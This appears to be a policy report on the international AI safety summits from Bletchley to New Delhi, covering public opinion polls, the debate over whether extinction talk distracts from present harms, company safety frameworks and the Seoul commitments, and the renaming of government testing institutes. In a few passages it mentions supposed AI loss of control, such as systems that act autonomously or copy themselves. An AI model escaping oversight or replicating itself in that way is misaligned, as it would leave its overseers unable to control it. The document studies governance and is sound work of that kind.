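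Not everyone who heard the warning became more worried. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Lack of exposure doesn't explain this difference well, since Allaham and colleagues found that right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones. President Trump's support for fast AI development may have influenced his voters. If so, a warning endorsed by foreign governments might also persuade one party more than the other.

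### Worried, but about other things first

The share of people who fear an AI catastrophe depends heavily on the question. Quinnipiac asked about concern that AI "could potentially threaten" survival, and even slightly worried people could say yes to that. In mid-September, the polling firm Public First asked 2,064 Americans how great the risk was that AI would destroy humanity. According to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% thought it would almost certainly do so, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%.

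A stricter question, put to 3,008 registered voters before the July break-in, produced a much lower figure. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top-two issue.

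People who say that extinction is likely but rank the cost of living above it may be answering such questions without thinking through what they imply. They probably do not expect to die soon. Politicians look at the ranking more than the stated belief about extinction, because few voters change their vote over an issue they put tenth.

Support for precautions is strong all the same. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans want companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development. Asked about pace, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. In Britain, 37% would pause work on the most powerful systems until stronger safeguards are in place, and 18% would stop it altogether, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*.

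Public First put similar questions to adults in six countries around the time of the UN General Assembly. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reported that about half would pause AI development to reduce the risks, from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, while 30% to 40% would continue for the benefits. Majorities in several of the countries would accept falling behind others for a safer approach. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of Americans thought developing AI safely mattered more than staying ahead of the world, and 23% thought the opposite.

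These questions are about what people want from their own country or its companies, not whether they support international rules. A voter can want American companies to slow down but distrust a UN agency that would make them do so. A leader who signs a call for restraint can fairly claim public support for it, but cannot tell from these answers whether voters want a treaty, an inspectorate or neither.

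Quinnipiac also asked which of the two risks worried people more. Although OpenAI's agents had been in the news for weeks, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and only 33% chose autonomous agents. Everyone can picture a person misusing AI, which may be one reason misuse has stayed on summit agendas longer than loss of control.

### The distraction objection

Many critics of Bletchley also complained that talk of extinction is harmful because it draws attention away from the damage AI already does. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* called for an end to talk of an AI doomsday and wrote that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public should assess extreme risks, quotes them and disagrees. A House of Lords committee thought that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though it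 accepted that nobody could rule out catastrophe.

Poorer countries have their own version of this complaint. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports the committee's view that wealthy people in the global North have treated extinction as the most important risk while ignoring suffering that has already begun elsewhere. Its example is misinformation campaigns in Kenya, which predate chatbots.

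The objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms depends on several claims all being true, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers in turn. In one version, the talk makes AI seem impressive and so attracts investment, which crowds out concern for present harms. But ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear. In another version, the talk gives technology executives a prominent place in the debate, where they argue for self-regulation. The article accepts that such lobbying could distract from present harms, but questions whether the executives owe their prominence to extinction talk, since the heads of very large companies usually get a hearing.

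*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by the University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi, describes three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. The experiments tested the simplest version of the distraction argument, that reading about extinction makes people worry less about everything else.

| | Date | Participants |
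|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 1 February 2024 | 3,000 in the United States |
| Study 2 | 21 May 2024 | 1,500 in Britain and 1,500 in the United States |
| Study 3 | 13 June 2024 | 4,800 in the United States |

The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years and how serious they would be. Study 2 took place on the day the Seoul summit opened, but any news from Seoul would have reached all four groups equally.

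The extinction headlines made readers more inclined to think AI could cause an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall, and in Study 1 it rose slightly. In Study 3, participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

One result did suggest that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of outcomes they had tested, the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The effect did not recur in the larger Study 3, which weakens the case for distraction.

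The experiments have limits that matter for summits. Participants were paid volunteers from an online panel who read five headlines in one sitting, whereas the critics fear the effect of years of coverage. Participants could also worry about two risks at once, but summit organisers have limited time, and sessions on loss of control leave less of it for discrimination. British officials deliberately left discrimination off the Bletchley agenda. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes between individuals and institutions, concluding that Hoes and Gilardi's result weighs against the distraction of individuals but leaves open whether institutions shift their agendas, money and expertise.

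The Paris summit is a rough test of that second possibility. When the organisers dropped extinction from the agenda, investment gained much more attention, while present harms gained little. This suggests that commercial interests are the stronger competitor for attention, although one summit with a host keen to attract investors is not enough to settle the question.

### Which message, and from whom

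Getting people to believe a warning is easier than getting them to act on it. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues, most of whom work for campaigning or communications organisations, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling, so they could not rate everything as important.

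Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mainly among the oldest participants and Trump voters, and those about existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about dangers unlike any they have experienced. They concede that *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, moved the public in 1983, but argue that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War.

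The test ranks messages against each other, so existential risk could come last and still move some people. It also predates the break-in at Hugging Face. Trippenbach and colleagues found no strong evidence of growing public fear of existential risk, but by September 2026 the polls looked very different. Their ranking may still hold, since the ideas about jobs and children have become more vivid too. A summit text will probably move more people if it warns about a nerve agent or an attack on a hospital network than if it warns about a threat to humanity.

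An official text might make a warning more credible. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so a warning from a government, or from governments as hostile to each other as China and the United States, ought to carry more weight. The message test gives some reason to doubt this. For jobs and children, stating the risk directly worked better than telling people how many others agreed, and a declaration is largely a list of who agreed. Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of their headlines but not the speaker, so their results don't show whether the speaker matters.

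Insiders who speak against their own employer's interest may be more convincing than either. In the British poll reported by LBC, almost one in four people said they had stopped using AI or cut back because of the recent warnings. Opinium, which ran the poll, thought that warnings from people inside the industry were getting through. But King Charles had also spoken of "existential dangers" to technology leaders at a meeting in Ayrshire, and the poll cannot separate his influence from that of an Anthropic researcher. People also tend to report more change in their habits than they make.

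A summit could leave people less worried. Viewers who see thirty governments sign a declaration may conclude that someone is dealing with the problem, particularly if the host tells them, as Sunak did, that they need not lose sleep over it. A host who treats the danger as science fiction might also reassure them. Both ideas are conjecture. The three-point fall in American concern between April and November 2023 is consistent with the first, but it could also be due to chance or to seven months of using ChatGPT without disaster. A poll of British viewers in the weeks before and after Bletchley would be a better test, because Sunak was talking mainly to them.

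## What did governments and companies do after the summits?

A summit's effect on companies and governments is easier to trace than its effect on public opinion, though it is hard to tell what they would have done without the summit. The safety policies that companies published just before Bletchley are a good test because outsiders can follow their history almost day by day.

### The safety policies of October 2023

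In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies before the summit. They did so on 27 October, five days before it opened, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine areas officials had asked about. The first is "responsible capability scaling", a way of managing risk as a company makes its models more capable.

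Ministers later told the UK Parliament that seven companies had published policies in response to Britain's work: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This is hard to dispute for the documents themselves, since competitors are unlikely to have answered the same nine questions at the same time without being asked.

But Britain did not invent the practices the companies described. METR introduced the idea of a policy tied to dangerous capabilities in 2023, and Anthropic issued the first one on 19 September, according to the version list in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Donelan's request went out the same month, and its first heading resembles the name of Anthropic's policy. British officials probably adopted an idea already circulating in the industry and asked every leading company for its own version.

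Another possible cause is the set of voluntary safety commitments that the same seven companies made to the Biden administration in July 2023. Because of those commitments, the companies probably already had much of the material for their answers to Donelan.

Anthropic and British ministers give different accounts of what led other AI companies to adopt safety policies. In a review of its policy's first two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its example had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within a few months, and did not mention any summit. British ministers credited their own request. Each side has a reason to overstate its influence, and both may be right about different companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were Anthropic's closest rivals and might well have responded to its policy with their own. The British request more likely made a difference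 to Amazon, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft. *On the UK Summit*, a commentary written soon after Bletchley, called the push for company policies an "area of strong substance" and remarked that "even Meta" had published one.

The companies published policies of mixed quality. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, compared the policies with 42 practices that the British government had recommended on the same day, and found that the companies fell short. MIRI, a research institute that fears advanced AI could wipe out humanity, called most of Britain's requests "fine asks" in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), but said that company policies could not deal with some of the priorities at all.

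The request therefore probably explains why these documents appeared when they did and why people could compare them. It is a much weaker explanation for the limits a few companies later placed on their own models. METR's first report on such policies, in August 2024, covered only three.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

Britain and South Korea asked for more at the next summit, and on 21 May 2024 they announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu. The policy archive AGORA keeps the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

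Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the summit in France. It also promised to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", explain how it chose them, and monitor how close its models come to them;
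- explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds, for example by changing how a model behaves or by protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft;
- set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and go on developing and deploying the model only if the remaining risk would stay below it.

The companies added that, "in the extreme", they would commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep its risks below the thresholds. No company has made a stronger promise at a summit. The companies also promised to invest in this work, assign staff to it, report publicly on it and explain how governments and other outsiders are involved in checking it.

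Two provisions weakened the promise. Companies would choose their own thresholds, with advice from their home governments only "as appropriate", so a company could set one too high to constrain its work. They also wrote that their approaches "may evolve in the future", as long as they publicly explained why.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, notes that the Seoul commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. These three leading companies therefore had little new to do. The commitments could change more at the other 13 companies, which now had a deadline.

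### Twelve frameworks from twenty signatories

MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined the commitments on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. That made 20 signatories, three of them Chinese.

METR's running list of published frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, had reached 11 by some point between February and August 2025, including a draft from xAI. By December, METR counted 12 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR names six signatories that have published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts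 IBM and Samsung as failures, for a total of eight.

The increase from three frameworks to eleven within a year is the best evidence that a summit changed what companies did. CSIS found that many signatories had met the deadline. However, European and American lawmakers were considering rules for frontier AI at the time, so companies also had reason to prepare for those. Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed nor published a framework, but that does not show that signing made the difference, because companies willing to sign a safety promise are probably more willing to write a safety policy anyway.

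The companies had also promised to do more than publish a document. Nine days after the Paris summit opened, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the original 16 had not met every part of the commitment. It named Meta and xAI among them, although both appear on METR's list.

Readers can check the three promises that matter most for catastrophic risk against METR's analysis of what the frameworks contain. The last column gives an overall grade from the research group SaferAI.

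| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development | SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
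| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | 16% |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 10% |
| Cohere | No | No | No | 8% |

Only six of the 20 signatories had written all three elements into a framework by the end of 2025. Some thresholds are specific. OpenAI, for instance, requires strong safeguards before it releases a model that could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

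### What the graders found

The SaferAI scores come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company's decisions. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it.

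The median framework scored 18%. A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from practices that at least one competitor has already adopted. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" without saying how they would measure severity. Stelling and colleagues looked for safeguards against loss of control but mostly found descriptions of open research problems. Cohere expressly declined to cover AI systems that act autonomously or copy themselves because it thought the research was too immature.

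Stelling and colleagues gave these low marks against a deliberately demanding standard, which older industries took decades to reach. They also graded only what companies had written, so a company could score well and then ignore its own policy, or score badly despite keeping every promise. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the G42 framework, which came third.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven experts graded nine companies after reading evidence on 37 indicators. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Anthropic received a C+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above C– on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling very advanced AI.

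eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Anthropic scored 2.66 out of 4, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. In the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous December, the same companies had scored 2.67, 2.31 and 2.08. The differences are too small to mean anything, but the leading companies had clearly not improved. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and panel members such as Stuart Russell have long criticised the industry, so a lenient result was unlikely. SaferAI, using a different method, also ranked Anthropic and OpenAI highest and found that even they fell well short of a good standard.

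Promises made outside the summits have had mixed results too. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the public conduct of 16 companies against their 2023 commitments to the American government. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights. The 53% can't be compared with SaferAI's 18% because the scales differ, but companies seem to treat voluntary promises to a single powerful government much as they treat promises made at a summit.

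### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google was the first leading company to face a widely reported accusation that it had broken its Seoul promises. According to PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information*, Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public for free on 25 March 2025 without publishing anything about safety tests. On 3 April the company's head of product for Gemini said there was no model card (a report on a model's abilities and safety) because the release was experimental. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported on 9 April that critics said Google had broken promises made to the American government and at the Seoul summit.

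Google later published a model card, but the dispute continued. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of violating its Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Des Browne, a former defence secretary, warned of a dangerous race if leading companies treated the commitments as optional. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had checked the model. But Google itself said it gave the institute the model only after releasing it to the public.

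Both sides could find support in the Seoul commitments. The companies had promised to assess risks before deploying a model and to report publicly on its abilities and limitations, but not to publish the report by the day of release. Google could therefore argue that publishing late did not break the promise. Its first explanation is weaker, because the companies had made no exception for experimental models, and people can misuse a publicly available model whether or not it is called experimental. On government testing, the companies had promised only to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", which is a hard promise to break.

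Nobody had the authority to decide who was right, because governments had announced the commitments without naming anyone to judge complaints. The lawmakers could do little more than write a letter. Stelling and colleagues report a similar case in July 2025, when xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. The following month xAI removed some specific capability thresholds that had appeared in its draft framework, including those for cyberattacks, which Grok 4 had already exceeded.

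### Why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

Anthropic had gone furthest towards the promise to stop. Until early 2026, it presented its policy as a public promise not to train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards could keep the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, three days after India released the New Delhi declaration, the company published a third version of the policy without that language.

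Anthropic mainly argued that one company can't make AI safe by pausing alone. If it paused while others continued, it expected to fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research, leaving the companies with the weakest safeguards to set the pace. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quoted Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as doubting that unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

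Anthropic also found its own thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer use those tests to establish whether the risk was low or high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time researchers finish such studies. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act together, but that mostly did not happen. Meanwhile, American federal policy had turned towards competition and growth, as had the last two summits.

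Williams and Freund, two researchers at the AI policy institute GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they point out that the pledge had always had an escape clause. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They think admitting this openly is better than retaining a promise the company would not follow, and they value the regular risk reports introduced at the same time. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards.

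Williams and Freund's worries are still serious. A pause by a leading company would have been a credible warning because the company would have had to sacrifice something, and it might have been strong enough to make governments act. Reporting that the risk is too high and then releasing the model anyway would not have that effect. Williams and Freund also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

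The Future of Life Institute found that by June 2026 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. These are four of the six companies whose frameworks had contained all three elements in METR's analysis six months earlier. The institute did not grade the other two, Microsoft and G42.

This does not clearly break the Seoul commitments. A company that no longer intends to stop when its safeguards fail has abandoned the substance of the promise "not to develop or deploy". But the signatories had reserved the right to change their approach if they explained why, and Anthropic explained its change at length. That provision was reasonable while the science was in its early stages, but it also let companies give up the most important commitment in the text without formally withdrawing from it.

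### The institutes and their access to models

Governments responded to the summits partly by creating bodies to test AI models. Sunak announced the British AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023, six days before Bletchley. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had been working inside the government for four months, according to Out-Law News, a legal news service. Britain would probably have had a testing body even without the summit. The American government announced its own institute on 1 November, while delegates were at Bletchley, but President Joe Biden had signed a broad executive order on AI two days earlier. The summit may have affected the date of the American announcement more than the decision to create the institute.

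The summits better explain the institutes that Japan, South Korea and Canada opened in 2024. These governments had no equivalent body before Bletchley, and in Seoul their leaders joined the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024).

An institute can do little without access to models, and access came slowly. At Bletchley, four major developers agreed to let governments test models before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given the British institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When the magazine asked about this, the responsible department said that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves". Access improved later that year. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in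 August, and the two institutes tested a new model from each company before release. But as the Gemini case shows, the companies still decided when to share a model.

Both governments then dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not deal with freedom of speech. In June the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as a break with regulation, although the centre was still meant to test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

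The changes affected work on catastrophic misuse less than one might expect from the new names, because weapons and cyberattacks stayed on both lists. The names matter more for relations with other countries, because a government that no longer has a "safety" institute will find it easier to keep that word out of an international text.

The institutes' international network followed the same course. Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, six months after leaders at the Seoul summit called for closer cooperation. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes technical work on how to test models, which members had already begun with joint exercises. It doesn't specify what governments should do with the results. This focus on technical work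 may have helped keep the United States in the network. The signatories of the Paris Call also wanted to build on this kind of work in November 2026.

### The thresholds that governments did not set

According to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, governments had hoped to discuss proposals for risk thresholds in France. The Paris statement did not include any such proposals, and no government seems to have set such a threshold since.

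Some laws do contain numerical thresholds, but these determine which companies have extra duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and California's law applies to developers that use more than 10^26. A company may still release a model trained with far more operations than either threshold.

Experts were still discussing the basic design of thresholds six months after the deadline. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, concluded that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds and governments should be able to enforce them. It also warned that companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a limit. The Seoul commitments left the choice of thresholds to companies, and this warning is a strong argument against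 doing so.

The difficulty of measuring whether a model has crossed a risk threshold partly excuses governments. Even Anthropic, with full access to its own models and a staff of specialists, could not always tell whether it had crossed a threshold it had set itself. An official who sees a model late, or only briefly, would find it harder. But this difficulty does not explain why governments published no proposals at all, since ministers had promised only to develop some for discussion. The likelier reason is political, because a government that sets a limit may one day have to halt work at a company whose investment it has sought.

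### From voluntary frameworks to law

Laws have since required some of what companies had volunteered. According to Williams and Freund, company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. Anthropic also wrote that the ideas behind the frameworks helped inform all three. Neither Williams and Freund nor Anthropic traced the laws to the Seoul summit.

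The EU code of practice and the California law nevertheless closely resemble the Seoul text in their passages on thresholds. METR quotes these passages from Measure 4.1 of the code and section 22757.12(a) of the law.

| | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU code of practice, 2025 | California SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds | The company, with government advice "as appropriate" | The company | The company |
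| What they must look like | Others should be able to assess whether a model has crossed them | "measurable", with at least one level that the model has not reached | Thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk |
| What happens to the framework | The company publishes it | The company gives it to the EU's AI Office | The company must publish it and comply with it |
| Legal force | None | A way of showing compliance with the AI Act | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

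None of the quoted passages refers to a summit. The drafters could have taken the idea from Seoul, the company frameworks or METR, which had proposed it before either. The timing in Europe is also evidence against Seoul as the original cause. The AI Act already called for a code of practice when EU governments gave it final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day the companies' commitments appeared.

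A summit could still affect European law indirectly. Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, recognise that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art" in managing risk. Leading companies that improve their voluntary frameworks may therefore raise the standard that European regulators expect of other companies. They could also lower it by weakening their frameworks together.

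Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a company for violating its own safety framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. This unintentionally gives companies a reason to promise less. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework to meet its legal duties, and two months later it dropped the pause pledge from its main policy. There is no evidence that the law caused Anthropic to drop the pledge, and the company gave other reasons. But legislators who want ambitious safety frameworks would do better to set a minimum in law than to rely on what companies volunteer.

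By 2026, legal deadlines were probably influencing companies more than the promises made in Seoul. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance dates approached. The original deadline for the frameworks was the Paris summit, hosted by the French government. Mistral, a French company, still had no full framework when the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, and it signed the Paris Call five months later.

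## Which features of a summit decide whether a warning gets through?

Organisers largely settle how clearly a summit will warn of catastrophic risk months before it opens, when they choose the themes, draw up the guest list and start drafting a text. The four AI summits give only rough evidence about which of these choices matters most, because several changed at once. Paris and New Delhi had more themes and far more guests than Bletchley, and their hosts were keener on investment. The special meetings of late 2026 and two older series, on nuclear security and climate change, provide some further evidence.

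### The host and the themes

Each summit's focus has largely followed its host's national priorities, as Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) observed just before the Paris summit in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo for the University of Oxford's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Its 30 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Henry de Zoete, who led Britain's work on the Bletchley summit. They saw advantages in letting the host decide. A government that sets the agenda has a strong reason to make the summit succeed, and a head of government who has staked their reputation on it can win promises that a committee could not. But the next host is free to drop whatever its predecessor left unfinished.

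Because the host controls the summit, a warning has its best chance of getting through when the host is alarmed, and a very poor chance otherwise. A participant in all four summits told a Carnegie Endowment podcast that the 2025 Paris summit turned towards economic opportunity partly because nobody, particularly in Europe, wanted to be seen only as a regulator for long. Hosts can change their minds, as Emmanuel Macron did between that summit and the Paris Call of November 2026, both of which he presided over.

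The number of themes mainly affects how much attention a danger gets. British officials built the Bletchley summit around two dangers, both potentially catastrophic. In New Delhi, safety was half of one of seven themes, which would have given it about 7% of the programme if the organisers had divided the time equally. A long list of themes explains a lack of sessions on catastrophic risk better than it explains the risk's absence from a summit's declaration, since the Bletchley declaration mentioned catastrophe while also covering privacy and the digital divide.

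Velasco and colleagues compared three possible scopes: the safety of advanced AI alone, advanced AI with its benefits included, and AI in general. They thought the narrowest would allow the most progress on risk but could look too negative to governments interested in the benefits. The broadest would bring in many more technology companies and might draw the talks into disputes about social media. They said the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, succeeded partly because its subject was clear.

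### Who is in the room

A summit's guest list can influence what leaders believe about expert opinion. Boursorama's *A Dublin, les 27 débattent pour la première fois des dangers* reports that EU heads of government invited the scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, to their November 2026 meeting in Dublin. Hinton was due to warn about cybersecurity, jobs and human rights, and Mensch to describe AI's potential for Europe's weak economy. Mensch had interpreted American companies' calls for a slowdown as an attempt to protect their lead. Leaders who hear one worried scientist and one confident company head may conclude that expert opinion is evenly divided, or that they must choose between safety and growth.

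The rank of the participants also matters. At Bletchley and Seoul, ministers from all the invited governments met in one session and a smaller group of leaders met in another. The ministers in Seoul described the dangers of AI much more precisely than the leaders had the day before. A host may therefore get a more precise warning from ministers, but it needs leaders to reach the public, because journalists follow them.

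Inviting more people can also improve a warning. According to Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva*, the New Delhi meeting brought in a wider range of participants and grounded discussion of governance in real conditions. The initiative and an Indian research centre brought nearly 50 academics and civil society leaders from poorer countries to the city and held two days of events. Someone from a country with no computer emergency team can explain what a cyberattack on its hospitals would involve, which a delegate from London may not know. Wider participation only helps if the programme includes a discussion of the danger.

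### Consensus texts and open calls

A declaration adopted by consensus can warn of risk no more strongly than its most reluctant signatory will accept, so adding another government either leaves the warning unchanged or weakens it. If each government independently had a 2% chance of blocking a particular warning, the warning would have a 57% chance of surviving among 28 governments (0.98²⁸) and a 16% chance among 90 (0.98⁹⁰).

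Many governments follow a larger ally, and few would wreck a summit over one phrase, so which governments are negotiating matters more than how many. At Bletchley, both the United States and China accepted the word "catastrophic". A determined objection from either could remove the word just as easily whether the text was for ten countries or ninety.

Hosts can avoid this problem in two ways. A chair can publish a summary in their own name, as Britain did at Bletchley, but then no government has endorsed it. Or a few governments can agree on a text and invite others to sign it, as Finland and Norway did in September 2026 and France did with the Paris Call. A reluctant government can decline to sign such a text but cannot weaken it. Both texts are much more specific about the dangers of frontier AI than the Paris and New Delhi declarations.

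The governments that matter most may not sign an open call. Neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories of either call. A reluctant government weakens a consensus text for everyone, whereas it can leave an open call unsigned and promise nothing. Companies can partly fill the gap by signing for themselves. Libnanews reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call although the US government did not, and that the call remains open to new supporters.

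### Nobody to keep the list

The AI summits have no permanent secretariat to organise meetings and keep records from one summit to the next. After each summit, the host's officials return to other work. The clearest loss has been the risk thresholds that ministers in Seoul hoped to discuss in Paris. No office was responsible for writing the proposals, so none had to report that they were missing. Velasco and colleagues also pointed out in 2025 that the early hosts knew a good deal about advanced AI but later ones might not. Without a secretariat, a new host has to learn the subject while organising the summit.

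Eighteen months later, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) updated the memo in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. They found that the series still relied on informal structures, agendas set by the host and an ad hoc secretariat, but that governments had announced hosts up to 2028, which gives each host more time to prepare.

### How far AI moves between summits

The intervals between summits have grown each time. Based on the dates in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), less than seven months separated Bletchley from Seoul. Sixteen months will separate New Delhi from Geneva.

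METR's "time horizon" is one measure of how much AI changes in that time. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon of the best systems doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and several estimates from 2026 put the recent doubling time at about four months. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*g*/*d*) over a gap of *g* months.

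| Interval between opening days | Months | Growth if doubling takes four months | Growth if doubling takes seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley to Seoul | 6.6 | 3.2 times | 1.9 times |
| Seoul to Paris | 8.7 | 4.5 times | 2.4 times |
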